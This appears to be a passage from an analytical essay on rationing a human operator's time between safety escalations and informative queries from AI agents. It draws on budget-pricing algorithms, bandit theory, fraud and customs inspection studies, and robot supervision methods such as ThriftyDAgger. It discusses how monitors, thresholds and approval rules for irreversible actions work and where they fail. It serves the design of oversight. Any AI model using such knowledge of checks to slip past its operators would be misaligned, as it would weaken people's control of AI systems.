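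Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, reverses the problem by setting a target for the quality of the agents' work and minimising the burden of oversight. The target then determines the multiplier. If the burden grew in proportion to the amount of oversight, the solution would select tasks by a ratio, much as the rule above does. Azevedo instead assumes that doubling the effort on one kind of task quadruples the burden, so the solution spreads oversight across many kinds.

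His model also shows when no price will help. In one example, an agent gets 55% of its outputs right, a reviewer catches 65% of the errors, and the target is 80% correct. Reviewing every output would add about 29 percentage points, and reaching the target takes 25, so the reviewer has to check 85% of the outputs. If the reviewer can't check that many, the designer has to improve the agent or lower the target.

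### Adjusting the price as the budget runs down

The right cut-off for asking a person depends on requests that haven't arrived yet. It can be set in advance from past data, but a fixed cut-off can let through far more or far fewer requests than planned. *LEASH* (2026) describes a system in which a small model does computer tasks and hands the difficult ones to a stronger model. Its designers chose thresholds meant to hand over 50% of tasks, but the actual rates were between 43% and 64%, partly because the new tasks differed from the ones used to set the thresholds. If a person had been taking over the tasks instead of the stronger model, a rate of 64% would have meant 28% more work than planned.

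Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, studied algorithms that adjust the price after every request. They had airlines and online advertisers in mind, but the same method works for an operator's time. It begins by dividing the budget evenly to get a target ρ, the number of minutes to spend per request. If the agent spends m_t minutes on request t, the simplest version of the update is

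λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + η(m_t − ρ)),

where η controls how fast the price moves. Spending more than the target raises the price, and spending less lowers it.

Suppose the operator has 200 minutes for 100 requests, so the target is two minutes each. The price starts at $2 a minute and η is 0.25.

1. The agent considers checking action A. The check is worth $20 and costs 4 × $2 = $8, so the agent asks. It has spent two minutes more than the target, and the price rises to $2.50.
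2. A question worth $12 would take six minutes, which now cost $15. The agent doesn't ask, and the price falls back to $2.
3. The question about the script is worth $27 if N is 9, and its three minutes cost $6. The agent asks, and the price rises to $2.25.

Balseiro and colleagues define regret as how far an algorithm falls short of the best use of the budget by someone who knew every request in advance. If the requests come independently from one fixed distribution, which the algorithm doesn't need to know, regret grows with the square root of the number of requests. With 100 times as many requests and 100 times the budget, the average shortfall per request is about a tenth as large. No algorithm can improve on that rate without further assumptions. The same rate holds when demand follows a regular cycle, such as busy mornings and quiet afternoons. If an opponent chooses the requests, the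 algorithm can guarantee only a fixed fraction of the best possible value.

They also proved that the algorithm never uses up the budget too early, whatever order the requests come in. This matters for safety because a valuable enough escalation will pass any threshold, but only if the operator has minutes left. If an agent used up the budget by noon, nobody would be left to check a dangerous action at three o'clock.

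An operator's time budget also refills each morning, whereas the basic model starts with a fixed budget. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023) studies budgets that can refill and proves that, under its assumptions, the prices stay below a fixed limit.

### When the agent doesn't know what answers are worth

Balseiro and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows each request's value and how much of the limited resource it will use before deciding, but an agent often doesn't know this. It may have to ask several questions about page layout before it finds out whether the answers are useful, and those questions take human time that its other requests also need.

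*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) studies this problem. In a *bandit problem*, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the one it chose. The paper's version adds a budget that the options use up at different, unknown rates. For an operator's agents, each option could be a type of request. One of the paper's algorithms keeps an optimistically high estimate of each option's value and an optimistically low estimate of the resources it uses. The algorithm gives each resource a weight, picks the option with the most estimated value for its weighted resource use, and then updates the weights. An option with few trials has wide margins of error, so its estimates are more optimistic and the algorithm is more likely to try it. As results come in, the margins shrink and the algorithm stops choosing the poor options.

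With m options, a budget of B and a best achievable total value of OPT, the regret is at most on the order of

√(m · OPT) + OPT · √(m/B),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here one use of an option yields at most one unit of value and takes at most one unit of the budget. With four types of request and B and OPT both at 400, the formula gives 80, or 20% of the best total. With both at 1,600, it gives 160, or 10%. The cost of finding out which requests are useful therefore becomes relatively small with a large budget, but an operator who can answer only 20 requests a day would have to wait weeks to see the benefit. The guarantee also assumes that each option's average value stays the same.

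Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, tested a related approach, dividing one budget of human labels among several tasks in which an AI system made predictions and people corrected them. Their algorithm used each new label both to improve the estimate for that label's task and to learn which tasks most needed more labels. For the same accuracy, it needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an equal split in one comparison and up to 4.5% fewer in another. These savings are useful, but they also suggest that an equal split can be a reasonable starting point when tasks have similar needs.

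### Why a second label is worth less

The first answer about the script is worth 2.7(1 + N), but a second answer to the same question is worth nothing, because the agent already knows what the script does. Most questions are less clear-cut, and the value of each further answer falls more gradually.

Suppose another script fails at some fixed rate, and the agent initially thinks every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The operator can watch a run and report whether it failed. The variance of the agent's estimate starts at 1/12 and averages 1/(6(n + 2)) after n reports. The second report therefore removes half as much variance as the first, and the tenth removes less than a twentieth as much.

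*Bandits with Knapsacks* assumes that every use of an option is worth the same on average, so it doesn't capture this decline. Badanidiyuru and colleagues point to later work by Agrawal and Devanur that allows for diminishing returns. If the agent weighs each answer against the minutes it takes, it asks about one kind of case until the next answer is worth less than those minutes, and then asks about something else.

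Checks on action A don't lose value in this way, so the thousandth is still worth $20. As an agent gains experience in a stable job, the best split of the budget should therefore shift from informative queries towards safety escalations. A change in the work, such as a new product line, would shift it back.

One important exception to declining value arises when a single report can't change the agent's decision. Suppose a failed run costs $1 and blocking the script costs $0.20, so the agent should run the script only if the estimated failure rate is below 20%. The estimate starts at 50% and falls to 33% after one successful run, 25% after two and exactly 20% after three. The agent would therefore change its decision only after four successes in a row. If it valued reports one at a time, it would find the first worthless and never ask for the second. It should instead calculate the value of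 four reports together and compare that with the minutes all four would take.

### One price, a reserved share or safety first

If the agent values escalations and queries on the same scale, it sends whichever is worth more per minute of the operator's time. Designers who are uneasy about that, as many would be, could reserve part of the operator's time for safety or have the operator answer every escalation before any query.

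Suppose the operator has 60 minutes a day. Safety checks and informative queries both start out worth $12 a minute, but that value falls by 20 cents for each minute spent on safety checks and by 30 cents for each minute spent on queries. If the agent's estimates are accurate, a single price for both gives 36 minutes to safety checks and 24 to queries. By then each is worth $4.80 a minute, so moving time from one to the other would gain nothing. The table compares this result with the alternatives, both when the agent's estimates are accurate and when it thinks safety checks are worth a tenth of their true value.

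| Rule | Value lost if estimates are right | Value lost if the agent undervalues safety tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Single price | 0% | 9.0% |
| Single price, with at least 30 minutes for safety | 0% | 1.8% |
| Fixed split: 45 minutes for safety, 15 for learning | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Strict priority for safety | 28.6% | 28.6% |

Strict priority does worst here because the whole hour goes to safety checks, although the last checks are worth almost nothing and the first questions would have been worth about $12 a minute. An agent using a single price would also spend the whole hour on checks if even the sixtieth minute of them were worth more than $12. Since a single price already gives safety absolute priority when the estimates justify it, the only reason to impose that priority in advance is distrust of the estimates.

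There are good reasons to distrust these calculated values, because two kinds of error both shift the budget away from safety. *Value of Information: Four Examples*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that decision analysis tends to assume a complete and unbiased model. If the agent hasn't thought of a way in which an action could do harm, that harm adds nothing to the calculated value of a check. The value of an informative query depends on N, so an agent that overestimates how often a question will come up can make almost any question look worthwhile.

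But strict priority is also vulnerable to bad estimates, because somebody has to decide what counts as a safety escalation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions will raise 10,000 false alarms in a million such actions. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 333 hours. If they all came before any informative query, the agents might never learn anything from their operator. The dangerous cases wouldn't necessarily get more attention either, because, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out, escalations about routine actions draw on the same limited attention that a dangerous action needs.

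Strict priority can even keep the number of escalations high. Suppose agents send 15 escalations a day and each takes four minutes, which fills the operator's hour. Five of them concern the same poorly documented tool. A ten-minute explanation from the operator would let the agents handle those five cases safely on their own, saving 20 minutes every day. But the operator never gets to the explanation, because strict priority puts every escalation ahead of it.

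A reserved share avoids this problem, but a fixed split can't adjust when the value of a minute changes. In the example, safety checks are worth only $3 a minute after 45 minutes, while queries are still worth $7.50 a minute after 15, so moving time to queries would at first gain about $4.50 a minute. Badanidiyuru and colleagues call it naive to explore options and use them in separate periods, because letting nearly every round serve both purposes is usually more efficient. The same applies to an operator's answers, since many of them serve both safety and learning.

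The best of these rules is probably a single price with a minimum for safety. In the example, the 30-minute minimum changes nothing when the estimates are right, because the price already gives safety 36 minutes. It also prevents most of the loss when the agent badly undervalues safety. These figures depend on the invented values, and a 50-minute minimum would have caused a large loss. But a minimum that rarely takes effect protects against a bad model with little loss. A similar minimum for learning would protect the ten-minute explanation. Designers who want something less rigid could use the method in *Regularized Online Allocation Problems* (2020), which combines the usual price updates with a preference about how to distribute the resource.

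### Can a catastrophe have a price?

Some people object that putting both requests on a single scale is wrong in principle, because no number of saved minutes or corrected reports could make up for a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues treat the number of questions and the agent's regret as separate objectives. They note that one could combine the two, but that it is unclear how to weigh them against each other.

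In the part of their work that deals only with avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues don't assign catastrophe a numerical value either. They use the probability of getting through every step without one, which is the product of the probabilities at each step. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of avoiding it throughout. At 99.99% per step, the chance is 90%. Because the probabilities multiply, later successes can't raise the overall chance again.

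The usual reply is that any fixed limit implies a price. Horvitz says that thresholds designers or users set by hand imply a hidden model of expected value. Suppose a company requires a four-minute check on any action with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and lets agents take all other actions alone. At the threshold, the operator spends 40,000 minutes, or about 667 hours, for each catastrophe prevented. If an hour of the operator's time is worth $60, the company is willing to pay up to about $40,000 to prevent a catastrophe.

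If a catastrophe would cost $100 million, a $4 check is worth making whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 25 million. Most companies would find that threshold surprisingly low, which is a good reason to calculate it. The 1 in 10,000 rule, which may have looked cautious, would let through actions up to 2,500 times as risky.

The reply shows that a trade-off exists, but it doesn't show that an agent can calculate it well. No agent today can reliably distinguish a risk of 1 in 25 million from one of 1 in 2.5 million, yet the value of the check differs tenfold between them. The objection is therefore more convincing about probabilities than about values. People may be able to agree on roughly how bad a disaster would be and still have no idea how likely a particular command is to cause one.

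The formula for an escalation suggests a way around part of this problem. Suppose erasing a file with a corrupted copy would lose $1 billion instead of $1,000. Without a check, the agent's best choice would be to block, at an expected loss of $29.40. A perfect check would therefore be worth that much, even if the loss from erasing the file were infinite. As long as the agent can safely refuse, a check can't be worth more than the benefit that refusing would give up.

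A designer can therefore set an absolute rule about acting and still use a price for asking. The rule would forbid the agent from taking any severe and irreversible action without approval, however unlikely the harm seems. The price would determine which blocked actions the operator should review. If the operator is too busy to review an action, the agent would leave it undone. With the original figures for action A, each unreviewed file would have an expected loss of $29.40 instead of $20. The designer pays the extra $9.40 to avoid relying on the agent's estimate of 2%.

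This approach works only if refusing is safe. An agent that controls a drone in flight or the cooling of a chemical plant can't stop and wait, because doing nothing could also cause a disaster. It has to compare the risk of acting with the risk of waiting, and if several such agents need the same operator at once, somebody has to decide in advance how much each risk matters.

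## Where the two rankings disagree: evidence from fraud investigation

Fraud teams face much the same choice as an agent's operator, and they record the results. A bank's software gives every card payment a risk score, but its investigators can check only a tiny share. Each check may stop a loss today, as a safety escalation does. It also gives the software a label that may help it catch later frauds, as an informative query does. Researchers can measure both benefits in frauds caught or money recovered.

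*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls investigating the most suspicious cases *exploitation* and investigating the most informative ones *exploration*. Most teams only exploit, so their software gets labels quickly only for cases it had already flagged, which gives its training data a *selection bias*. In some studies this bias did no measurable harm, but in one it cost a customs office most of the revenue it could have collected.

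### A hundred checks a day

In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues replayed 60 days of investigations on 12 million card transactions from the payments company Worldline. Investigators could check 100 of about 200,000 transactions each day. The baseline strategy checked the 100 with the highest risk scores. The exploratory strategies checked the top 95 and chose the other five differently, for example at random or by uncertainty sampling. The software then retrained on the investigators' answers.

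The two rankings prioritized cases with very different fraud rates. Fraud made up 61.9% of cases scored above 0.99, but only 0.35% of cases scored between 0.49 and 0.51, where the classifier was most uncertain. At those rates, checking five cases a day would find about three frauds a day in the top band and about one every two months in the middle band.

Part of this gap arises because Carcillo and colleagues trained the classifier on a balanced mix of fraudulent and genuine cases, so a score of 0.5 did not mean a 50% chance of fraud. Calculated from the actual fraud rates, entropy was about 0.03 bits per case in the middle band and 0.96 bits in the top band. With accurate probabilities, uncertainty sampling would have chosen many of the same cases as the baseline.

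Random exploration and a method that looked for statistically unusual transactions both did significantly worse than the baseline, and no exploratory strategy beat it on its own. The largest gain took none of the investigators' time. Each day, the researchers labelled 1,000 randomly chosen unchecked transactions as genuine. About 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent, so about two of those labels would have been wrong. Precision, the share of the 100 alerts that turned out to be fraud, improved by 5.84%. When the researchers also replaced five high-risk checks with uncertainty-based ones, precision improved by 5.15%, so the exploratory checks added nothing.

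The presumed-genuine cases probably helped because a model trained only on the riskiest transactions rarely sees an ordinary one. An agent could presume its routine actions harmless too, but it would then learn that any unnoticed harm was acceptable.

Carcillo and colleagues say exploration failed because fraud is rare and the exploration budget was small. This seems right, since five random checks a day would produce 300 labels in 60 days and, on average, find fewer than one fraud. The short period also left little time for any early discovery to improve later detection.

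### Letting results choose the strategy

A bandit algorithm can choose among strategies as results come in. Marfaing and Garcia (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, gave their algorithm five strategies: two that picked the highest-risk cases, one that picked cases at random and two from active learning. At each step, the algorithm drew one strategy according to their weights. If the chosen case was a fraud, it multiplied that strategy's weight by 1.2, and otherwise by 0.8.

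On three benchmark datasets, the mixture did about as well as always checking the highest-risk case, and both beat the active-learning strategies. Even 100 steps of active learning at the start gave no net benefit, because the improvement in the model never made up for the delay in finding frauds.

Exploration had little chance to succeed in this test. The datasets didn't change over time, and a model that never retrained did nearly as well as one that retrained after every answer, so new labels added little. A strategy also gains weight only for frauds it finds immediately. If an exploratory check turns up a legitimate case, the strategy loses weight, even if that label later helps find ten frauds.

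Marfaing and Garcia argue that European data-protection law requires a person to verify a fraud before anyone is punished for it, so a more accurate classifier is useful only if it leads investigators to more frauds. But when an agent handles most decisions alone, a better model also improves the decisions nobody reviews.

### How a model can stay wrong

The strongest theoretical case for exploration is that checking only high risks can leave a model permanently wrong. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer whose claims have two features, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The chance of fraud is

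P(fraud) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)).

The true weights θ₁ and θ₂ are both 1, but the insurer's initial estimates are 2 and 1. It always investigates the claim with the highest predicted risk, which has both features at 1. The result depends only on the sum of the weights, so the insurer eventually learns that they add up to 2. But weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the results just as well as the true ones.

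Since the insurer starts out equally unsure of both weights, its estimates should approach 1.5 and 0.5, and further investigations would not correct them, however many it ran. It would predict a risk of 82% for a claim with only the first feature and 62% for a claim with only the second, although the true risk is 73% for both.

Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims to investigate at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted risk. If three claims have predicted risks of 60%, 30% and 10%, the insurer investigates the first 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%. Over 50 simulated runs of 1,000 investigations each, the estimates settled around the true weights under this rule and around wrong ones under the usual rule.

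The difference lies in how much the investigated claims vary. Revelas and colleagues conjecture that a rule will learn the true weights if the average of xxᵀ over the investigated claims approaches a fixed invertible matrix, where x is the column vector of a claim's features. If every investigated claim is (1, 1), all four entries of that matrix are 1, so it has no inverse. Revelas and colleagues haven't proved the conjecture, or that their randomised rule always learns the right weights.

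They also compared their rule with *Thompson sampling*, a standard bandit method, which divided claims into 50 groups and estimated a separate fraud rate for each. It learned the high rates early but still estimated the low ones poorly after 1,000 investigations, because it rarely chose those groups. The randomised rule had an advantage in this comparison because the simulation gave it the correct formula for fraud, which a real insurer wouldn't know, and let every result inform every prediction.

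An insurer with a wrong model doesn't always catch less fraud. In the two-feature simulation, a claim with both features at 1 is the most likely to be fraudulent. The usual rule would find fraud in about 88% of its investigations, and the randomised rule in about 73%. The wrong weights matter when no such claim arrives and the insurer has to rank the others, or when the pattern of fraud changes.

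Choosing transactions at random, in direct proportion to their risk, can also catch far fewer frauds when fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of a day's 200,000 transactions each have a 60% chance of fraud and the rest each have a 0.1% chance. Because there are so many low-risk transactions, only about a fifth of 100 checks would go to the high-risk group. The team would catch about 13 frauds, compared with about 60 if it checked all 100 high-risk transactions.

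### Countries that inspected everything

Revelas and colleagues point out that a fair test on real data would need claims that investigators chose at random. Customs records from several African countries come close, because officers there inspected nearly every import. Researchers can therefore replay any selection rule on these records and see what it would have found.

Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, did this using four or five years of data from each of three countries, identified only by letters. In their replay, officers inspected all imports at first, then soon cut back to 10%, and the model was retrained every week. The table shows the extra tax collected as a share of the most that the same number of inspections could have collected.

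| Country | Share of imports that were illicit | Highest risk only | 90% highest risk, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6% | 0.596 | 0.615 |
| N | 4.1% | 0.832 | 0.840 |
| T | 8.2% | 0.156 | 0.567 |

In country T, random checks more than tripled revenue. Trade was changing, and for one type of product, a new country replaced the main suppliers within two years. A model that selected only the highest-risk items kept returning to familiar importers. It chose 410,949 items from 1,392 importers, while a mixed strategy explored 41,100 items from 8,744 importers and used the results to choose its high-risk inspections.

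The risk-only model mostly selected items that the mixed strategy did not. Only 5.9% of these items were fraudulent, less than the 8.2% average for all imports, so the model did worse than chance on most of its list. Among the items that only the mixed strategy's high-risk component selected, 36.4% were fraudulent.

One importer's record shows how a single label can help a model catch later frauds. Officers hadn't inspected any of the importer's first 59 transactions, eight of which were fraudulent. An exploratory check then found fraud on a $478 shipment and brought in $71 of extra tax. Over the next eight months, the updated model caught two more of the importer's frauds, worth $774 and $2,387. The mixed strategy inspected 1,652 importers with a similar pattern of occasional fraud, while the risk-only strategy inspected 74.

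How the office explored mattered much less than whether it explored at all. In country T, the best of three more elaborate methods scored 0.577, compared with 0.567 for random checks. Kim and colleagues advise customs offices to start with a simple method.

### How much to explore

The best share of exploration varies widely between countries. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) added a fourth country, C, and tried fixed exploration shares from 0 to 100%. The best share was 20% in country C, 10% in T, and zero in M and N. Concept drift is a change over time in the patterns a model learned from past data. In country C, checking only the highest risks worked best until 2018, when the pattern of trade changed.

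These results differ slightly from those of Kim and colleagues, who found small gains from exploration in M and N. The two studies used different prediction models, and Mai and colleagues inspected only 2% of imports in M. The best share of exploration therefore seems to depend on the model and the inspection budget as well as the country.

Mai and colleagues also built a system, ADAPT, that adjusts the exploration share automatically. It gives new import declarations a drift score between 0 and 1 based on how much they differ from those of the previous four weeks. A bandit algorithm then chooses an exploration share within 0.25 of that score, based on how precise past inspections were.

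In country T, ADAPT's precision was 0.352, where 1 is the best achievable. Checking only the highest risks scored 0.144, and the fixed share that proved best in hindsight scored 0.354. In country M, where no exploration was needed, ADAPT scored 0.587 and checking only the highest risks scored 0.655, so the automatic adjustment lowered precision by about 7% of the best achievable.

The drift score is also a crude guide. It ended at about 0.2 in both C and N, although the best exploration share was 20% in C and zero in N. Trade can change without bringing in new kinds of fraud, and exploration helps mainly when new kinds appear. Among new importers in country T, inspections chosen by ADAPT yielded 13.2% of the available revenue, compared with 1.1% from checking only the highest risks.

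### Finding out what nobody checked

Exploratory checks also help an organisation estimate how much fraud it misses. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year partly for this purpose. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used such audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one set of audits could both recover tax and estimate the average underpayment. Each rule for selecting audits chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

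One of their rules, Adaptive Bin Sampling, favours riskier returns but gives every return some chance of being audited. A designer can adjust how strongly it favours high risks, which avoids the problem of direct proportionality when fraud is rare. The estimate weights each audited return by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a return with a 1% chance stands for 100 returns. This removes the bias on average, but a few heavily weighted returns can make a single estimate very inaccurate.

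In the table, bias is the average error of the estimate, and spread is the estimate's standard deviation over 20 repetitions. The last column is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Rule | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 18.6% |
| 10% random, the rest highest predicted | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 9.7% |
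| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 14.8% |

The first three rules recovered similar amounts, with overlapping margins of error. Henderson and colleagues favour Adaptive Bin Sampling because public agencies often need estimates without bias. An operator who only wants to know roughly how often an agent goes wrong might do better with the 10% random sample, which had the smallest combined error and cost about 5% of the revenue. But random audits also fall more often on people who have done nothing wrong.

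### When exploration is worth its cost

One reason exploration did so much better in customs than in card fraud may be that card companies get most of their labels without investigating. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe how investigators label a few alerts quickly, while labels for most other transactions arrive later. If a cardholder hasn't reported a payment after about a week, the company can usually assume that it was genuine. A customs office may never learn whether a crate it didn't open was fraudulent. An agent can make mistakes of both kinds. Someone may complain about a wrong total in a sales report by the next morning, but a customer may never find out that the agent disclosed their address.

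Even a week's delay gives fraudsters an opening. Soemers, Brys and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* that if fraudsters find a kind of payment that gets low scores, nobody checks it, so the next model will probably give it low scores too. Their system groups similar payments and keeps many models, each trained on a different random part of the data. For each decision, it picks one model at random and checks the payment that model ranks highest, so it explores where the models disagree.

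In a replay of 48 hours of real card payments, with one check every 800 seconds, this system eventually caught significantly more fraud by value than standard models. Its advantage was clearest in simulations where fraudsters changed their behaviour after being caught. But unlike the standard models, it also updated itself after every check, so exploration may account for only part of the gain.

A system can also respond to drift by giving less weight to old evidence. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a working e-commerce system that does this and also prepares settings in advance for different numbers of investigators. Giving old frauds less weight helps the system adapt to new patterns, but it still needs labels to learn what those patterns are.

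The length of the job matters too. When Kim and colleagues repeated their test on one year of artificial data, 10% random checks reduced revenue from 0.303 to 0.291, about 4%. In country T, leaving out random checks lost 72% of the revenue that the mixed strategy collected. If the work will continue for years and mistakes can go unreported, an organisation that doesn't know whether its work is changing has good reason to explore a little. For a two-month job where complaints arrive promptly and risks are stable, checking the highest risks is probably enough.

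The loss stays small partly because exploratory checks replace the least suspicious cases on the list. An agent could follow the same rule by replacing its least valuable escalations with informative queries. This works only if its risk estimates are good enough to keep a disastrous action out of the escalations it drops. An agent that skips the wrong check may destroy the only copy of a file, which is a more serious loss than the tax a customs office misses on one fraudulent shipment.

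## Separate triggers for danger and novelty in robot supervision

An operator who helps a robot usually takes over the controls, whereas a fraud investigator supplies only a label. Each move the operator makes may prevent a failure, and it also gives the robot an example to copy. The robot therefore has two reasons to ask for help, and *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives each its own trigger. The robot asks when a situation is unfamiliar or when it expects to fail.

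### How the two triggers work

The robot learns by imitation. An operator demonstrates a task a few dozen times, and a neural network learns to predict the operator's move in each situation. But small errors soon take the robot into situations the operator never demonstrated, where it has nothing to copy. *Interactive imitation learning* fills these gaps by letting the operator take over while the robot works and adding those moves to the training data. In *human-gated* versions, the operator watches constantly and decides when to step in. ThriftyDAgger is *robot-gated*, so the robot decides when to ask for help.

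To measure novelty, the system trains five networks on different random samples of the operator's moves. The networks predict nearly the same move in familiar situations, but their predictions differ more in unfamiliar ones. Novelty is the variance of these predictions, averaged over the components of the move. If all five networks predict moving the arm 1 cm to the right, the variance is zero. If they predict −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 cm, it is 2 cm².

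The risk trigger is for situations that are familiar but difficult. When the robot lowers a ring over a peg, the five networks may agree and still be slightly off. Another network therefore estimates Q, the probability that the robot will finish the task from its current situation without help, and

Risk = 1 − Q.

During training, the target for Q is 1 if the task is complete, and otherwise 0.9999 times the estimate for the next step. Each success therefore raises the estimates for the steps that led to it. Situations that usually lead to success end up with values near 1, and those from which the robot rarely recovers end up near 0.

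The robot asks for help if either measure passes its threshold. The operator then keeps control until the robot's suggested move is close to the operator's own and the risk has dropped below its median. Because the conditions for handing back control are much stricter than those for asking, the operator gets fewer but longer interruptions.

Designers choose a target request rate, such as 1%, and the system derives the thresholds for asking from it. The system sets the novelty threshold so that only 1% of the situations visited so far exceed that threshold, and it sets the risk threshold in the same way.

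### What each trigger contributed

Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. Every version started with 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 moves, some by the robot and some by the operator, with a target rate of 1%. They then tested each version 100 times alone and 20 times with an operator available. The table also includes HG-DAgger, a human-gated method.

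| Version | Requests or takeovers in training | Operator's share of 10,000 moves | Successes alone (of 100) | Successes with help (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both triggers | 84 | 4,153 | 73 | 20 |
| No novelty trigger | 60 | 2,555 | 49 | 12 |
| No risk trigger | 87 | 936 | 49 | 18 |
| Operator decides (HG-DAgger) | 124 | 1,705 | 57 | 20 |

Removing either trigger led to 24 fewer successes out of 100. But the comparison doesn't isolate the triggers' effect, because the full version also received far more teaching, which may account for some of its advantage. Without the risk measure, the operator hands back control after about 11 moves on average instead of 49, so the robot gets less than a quarter as many examples.

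The amount of teaching doesn't fully explain the results, though. The novelty-only version matched the risk-only version with 63% fewer operator moves. The difference was larger on a harder task, stacking one block on another. There, the risk-only version had 1,922 operator moves and succeeded 8 times in 100, while the novelty-only version had 841 and succeeded 31 times. With both triggers, the robot succeeded 52 times. Each operator move seems to have taught the robot more when the request was about an unfamiliar situation, as one would expect of informative queries.

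More surprisingly, the robot without the novelty trigger failed in 8 of 20 attempts even after training, with an operator on call, and asked for help only 12 times in all. The likely reason is that the risk network is unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Hoque and colleagues say that its estimates deserve trust only near the situations it has trained on. The novelty trigger therefore works as a safety escalation as well as a learning aid, because it covers dangers that the risk estimate can't detect. By comparison, the two failures without the risk trigger are weak evidence that removing it did harm, since a robot that succeeds 95% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least twice in 20 attempts.

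A smaller test, in which a physical surgical robot threaded a cable around four pegs, gave similar results. Without human help, the robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts when trained with ThriftyDAgger, 10 when trained with HG-DAgger, and none when trained only on the initial demonstrations. With help available, it succeeded every time under both interactive methods.

### A 1% target that can become 2%

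The 1% target applies to each trigger separately. In the ring task, the measured rates were 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk, so the total can approach twice the target when few situations pass both thresholds. A third trigger, such as one for expensive actions, would raise the ceiling on the total to 3%.

The target also limits how often the robot asks and leaves open how long each answer takes. With a target of 1%, the operator still made 42% of the moves in training. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the operator as

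B = C · (L + I),

where C is the number of handovers, I is the average number of moves the operator makes in each, and L is the time lost in switching, measured in moves. SafeDAgger, an older method that asks when it predicts that its move would differ from the operator's, made 334 requests but used only 1,540 operator moves. ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower only if each switch costs more than about 10 moves. That is plausible for someone who has to stop writing a report, but not for a full-time operator who is already at the controls.

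A more basic problem is that the method doesn't compare the value of the two kinds of request. Each trigger gets the same target rate, whether the answers prevent expensive failures or teach the robot something it will never need again. A designer could set separate targets, such as 0.5% for novelty and 1.5% for risk, but choosing them well would require the same estimates of value as setting a single price for the operator's time.

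Thresholds of this kind are also relative. With a 1% target, a robot will ask about the riskiest 1% of its situations even if it has only a 3% chance of failing in them. Another robot might have a 60% chance of failing in a tenth of its situations, but with the same target it will ask about only a tenth of those. Hoque and colleagues suggest varying the target, with a lower rate at night when fewer operators are available and a higher one during training. This would change the number of requests but not how they are split between the two triggers.

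### Ten people with three robots each

In a study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task while playing a card-matching game that required concentration. When a robot asked for help, a chime sounded and the participant left the game to take over. Under HG-DAgger, participants had no game to play. They watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in.

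| Method | Requests or takeovers | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | no game |

ThriftyDAgger's robots completed 80% more tasks than those of the next best method, and participants found 58% more pairs in the game. Participants found SafeDAgger frustrating because it interrupted them often and seemed to request help in very similar situations repeatedly. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger that makes interventions longer and less frequent. Under HG-DAgger, participants struggled to keep track of three robots at once, even without the game.

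This is some of the more direct evidence that better-chosen requests help the person as well as the robots. Unlike in the training experiment, ThriftyDAgger also needed the fewest operator moves (179, compared with 198 to 234 for the other methods). But the study didn't include versions with only one trigger, so it can't show whether the benefit came from detecting danger, detecting novelty or switching less often.

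### A hundred robots and ten operators

In a fleet, more robots may pass a threshold than there are operators to help them. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaced the thresholds with a ranking. At each step, the system ranks the robots that need help and sends any free operator to the one at the top. All the robots share one policy, so a lesson for one improves the whole fleet.

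The proposed ranking, C.U.R., puts stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting stuck. A stuck robot has fallen over or dropped what it was holding, and only a person can reset it. Uncertainty is again the disagreement among an ensemble of networks. In the simulations, a robot counts as at risk when its estimated chance of getting stuck is above 50%.

This order is nearly the reverse of putting safety first. Resetting a fallen robot gets it working again only after the harm has happened. Helping an uncertain robot is mainly an informative query. Requests from robots that are about to fail, which resemble safety escalations, come last. That is reasonable in these simulations because a reset and the shortest period of remote control each take five steps, so preventing a fall uses at least as much operator time as resetting the robot afterward. The same order would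 be dangerous if a fall could wreck the robot or injure somebody.

Hoque and colleagues judge a ranking by its *return on human effort*:

ROHE = (M / N) · total reward / (1 + total operator time).

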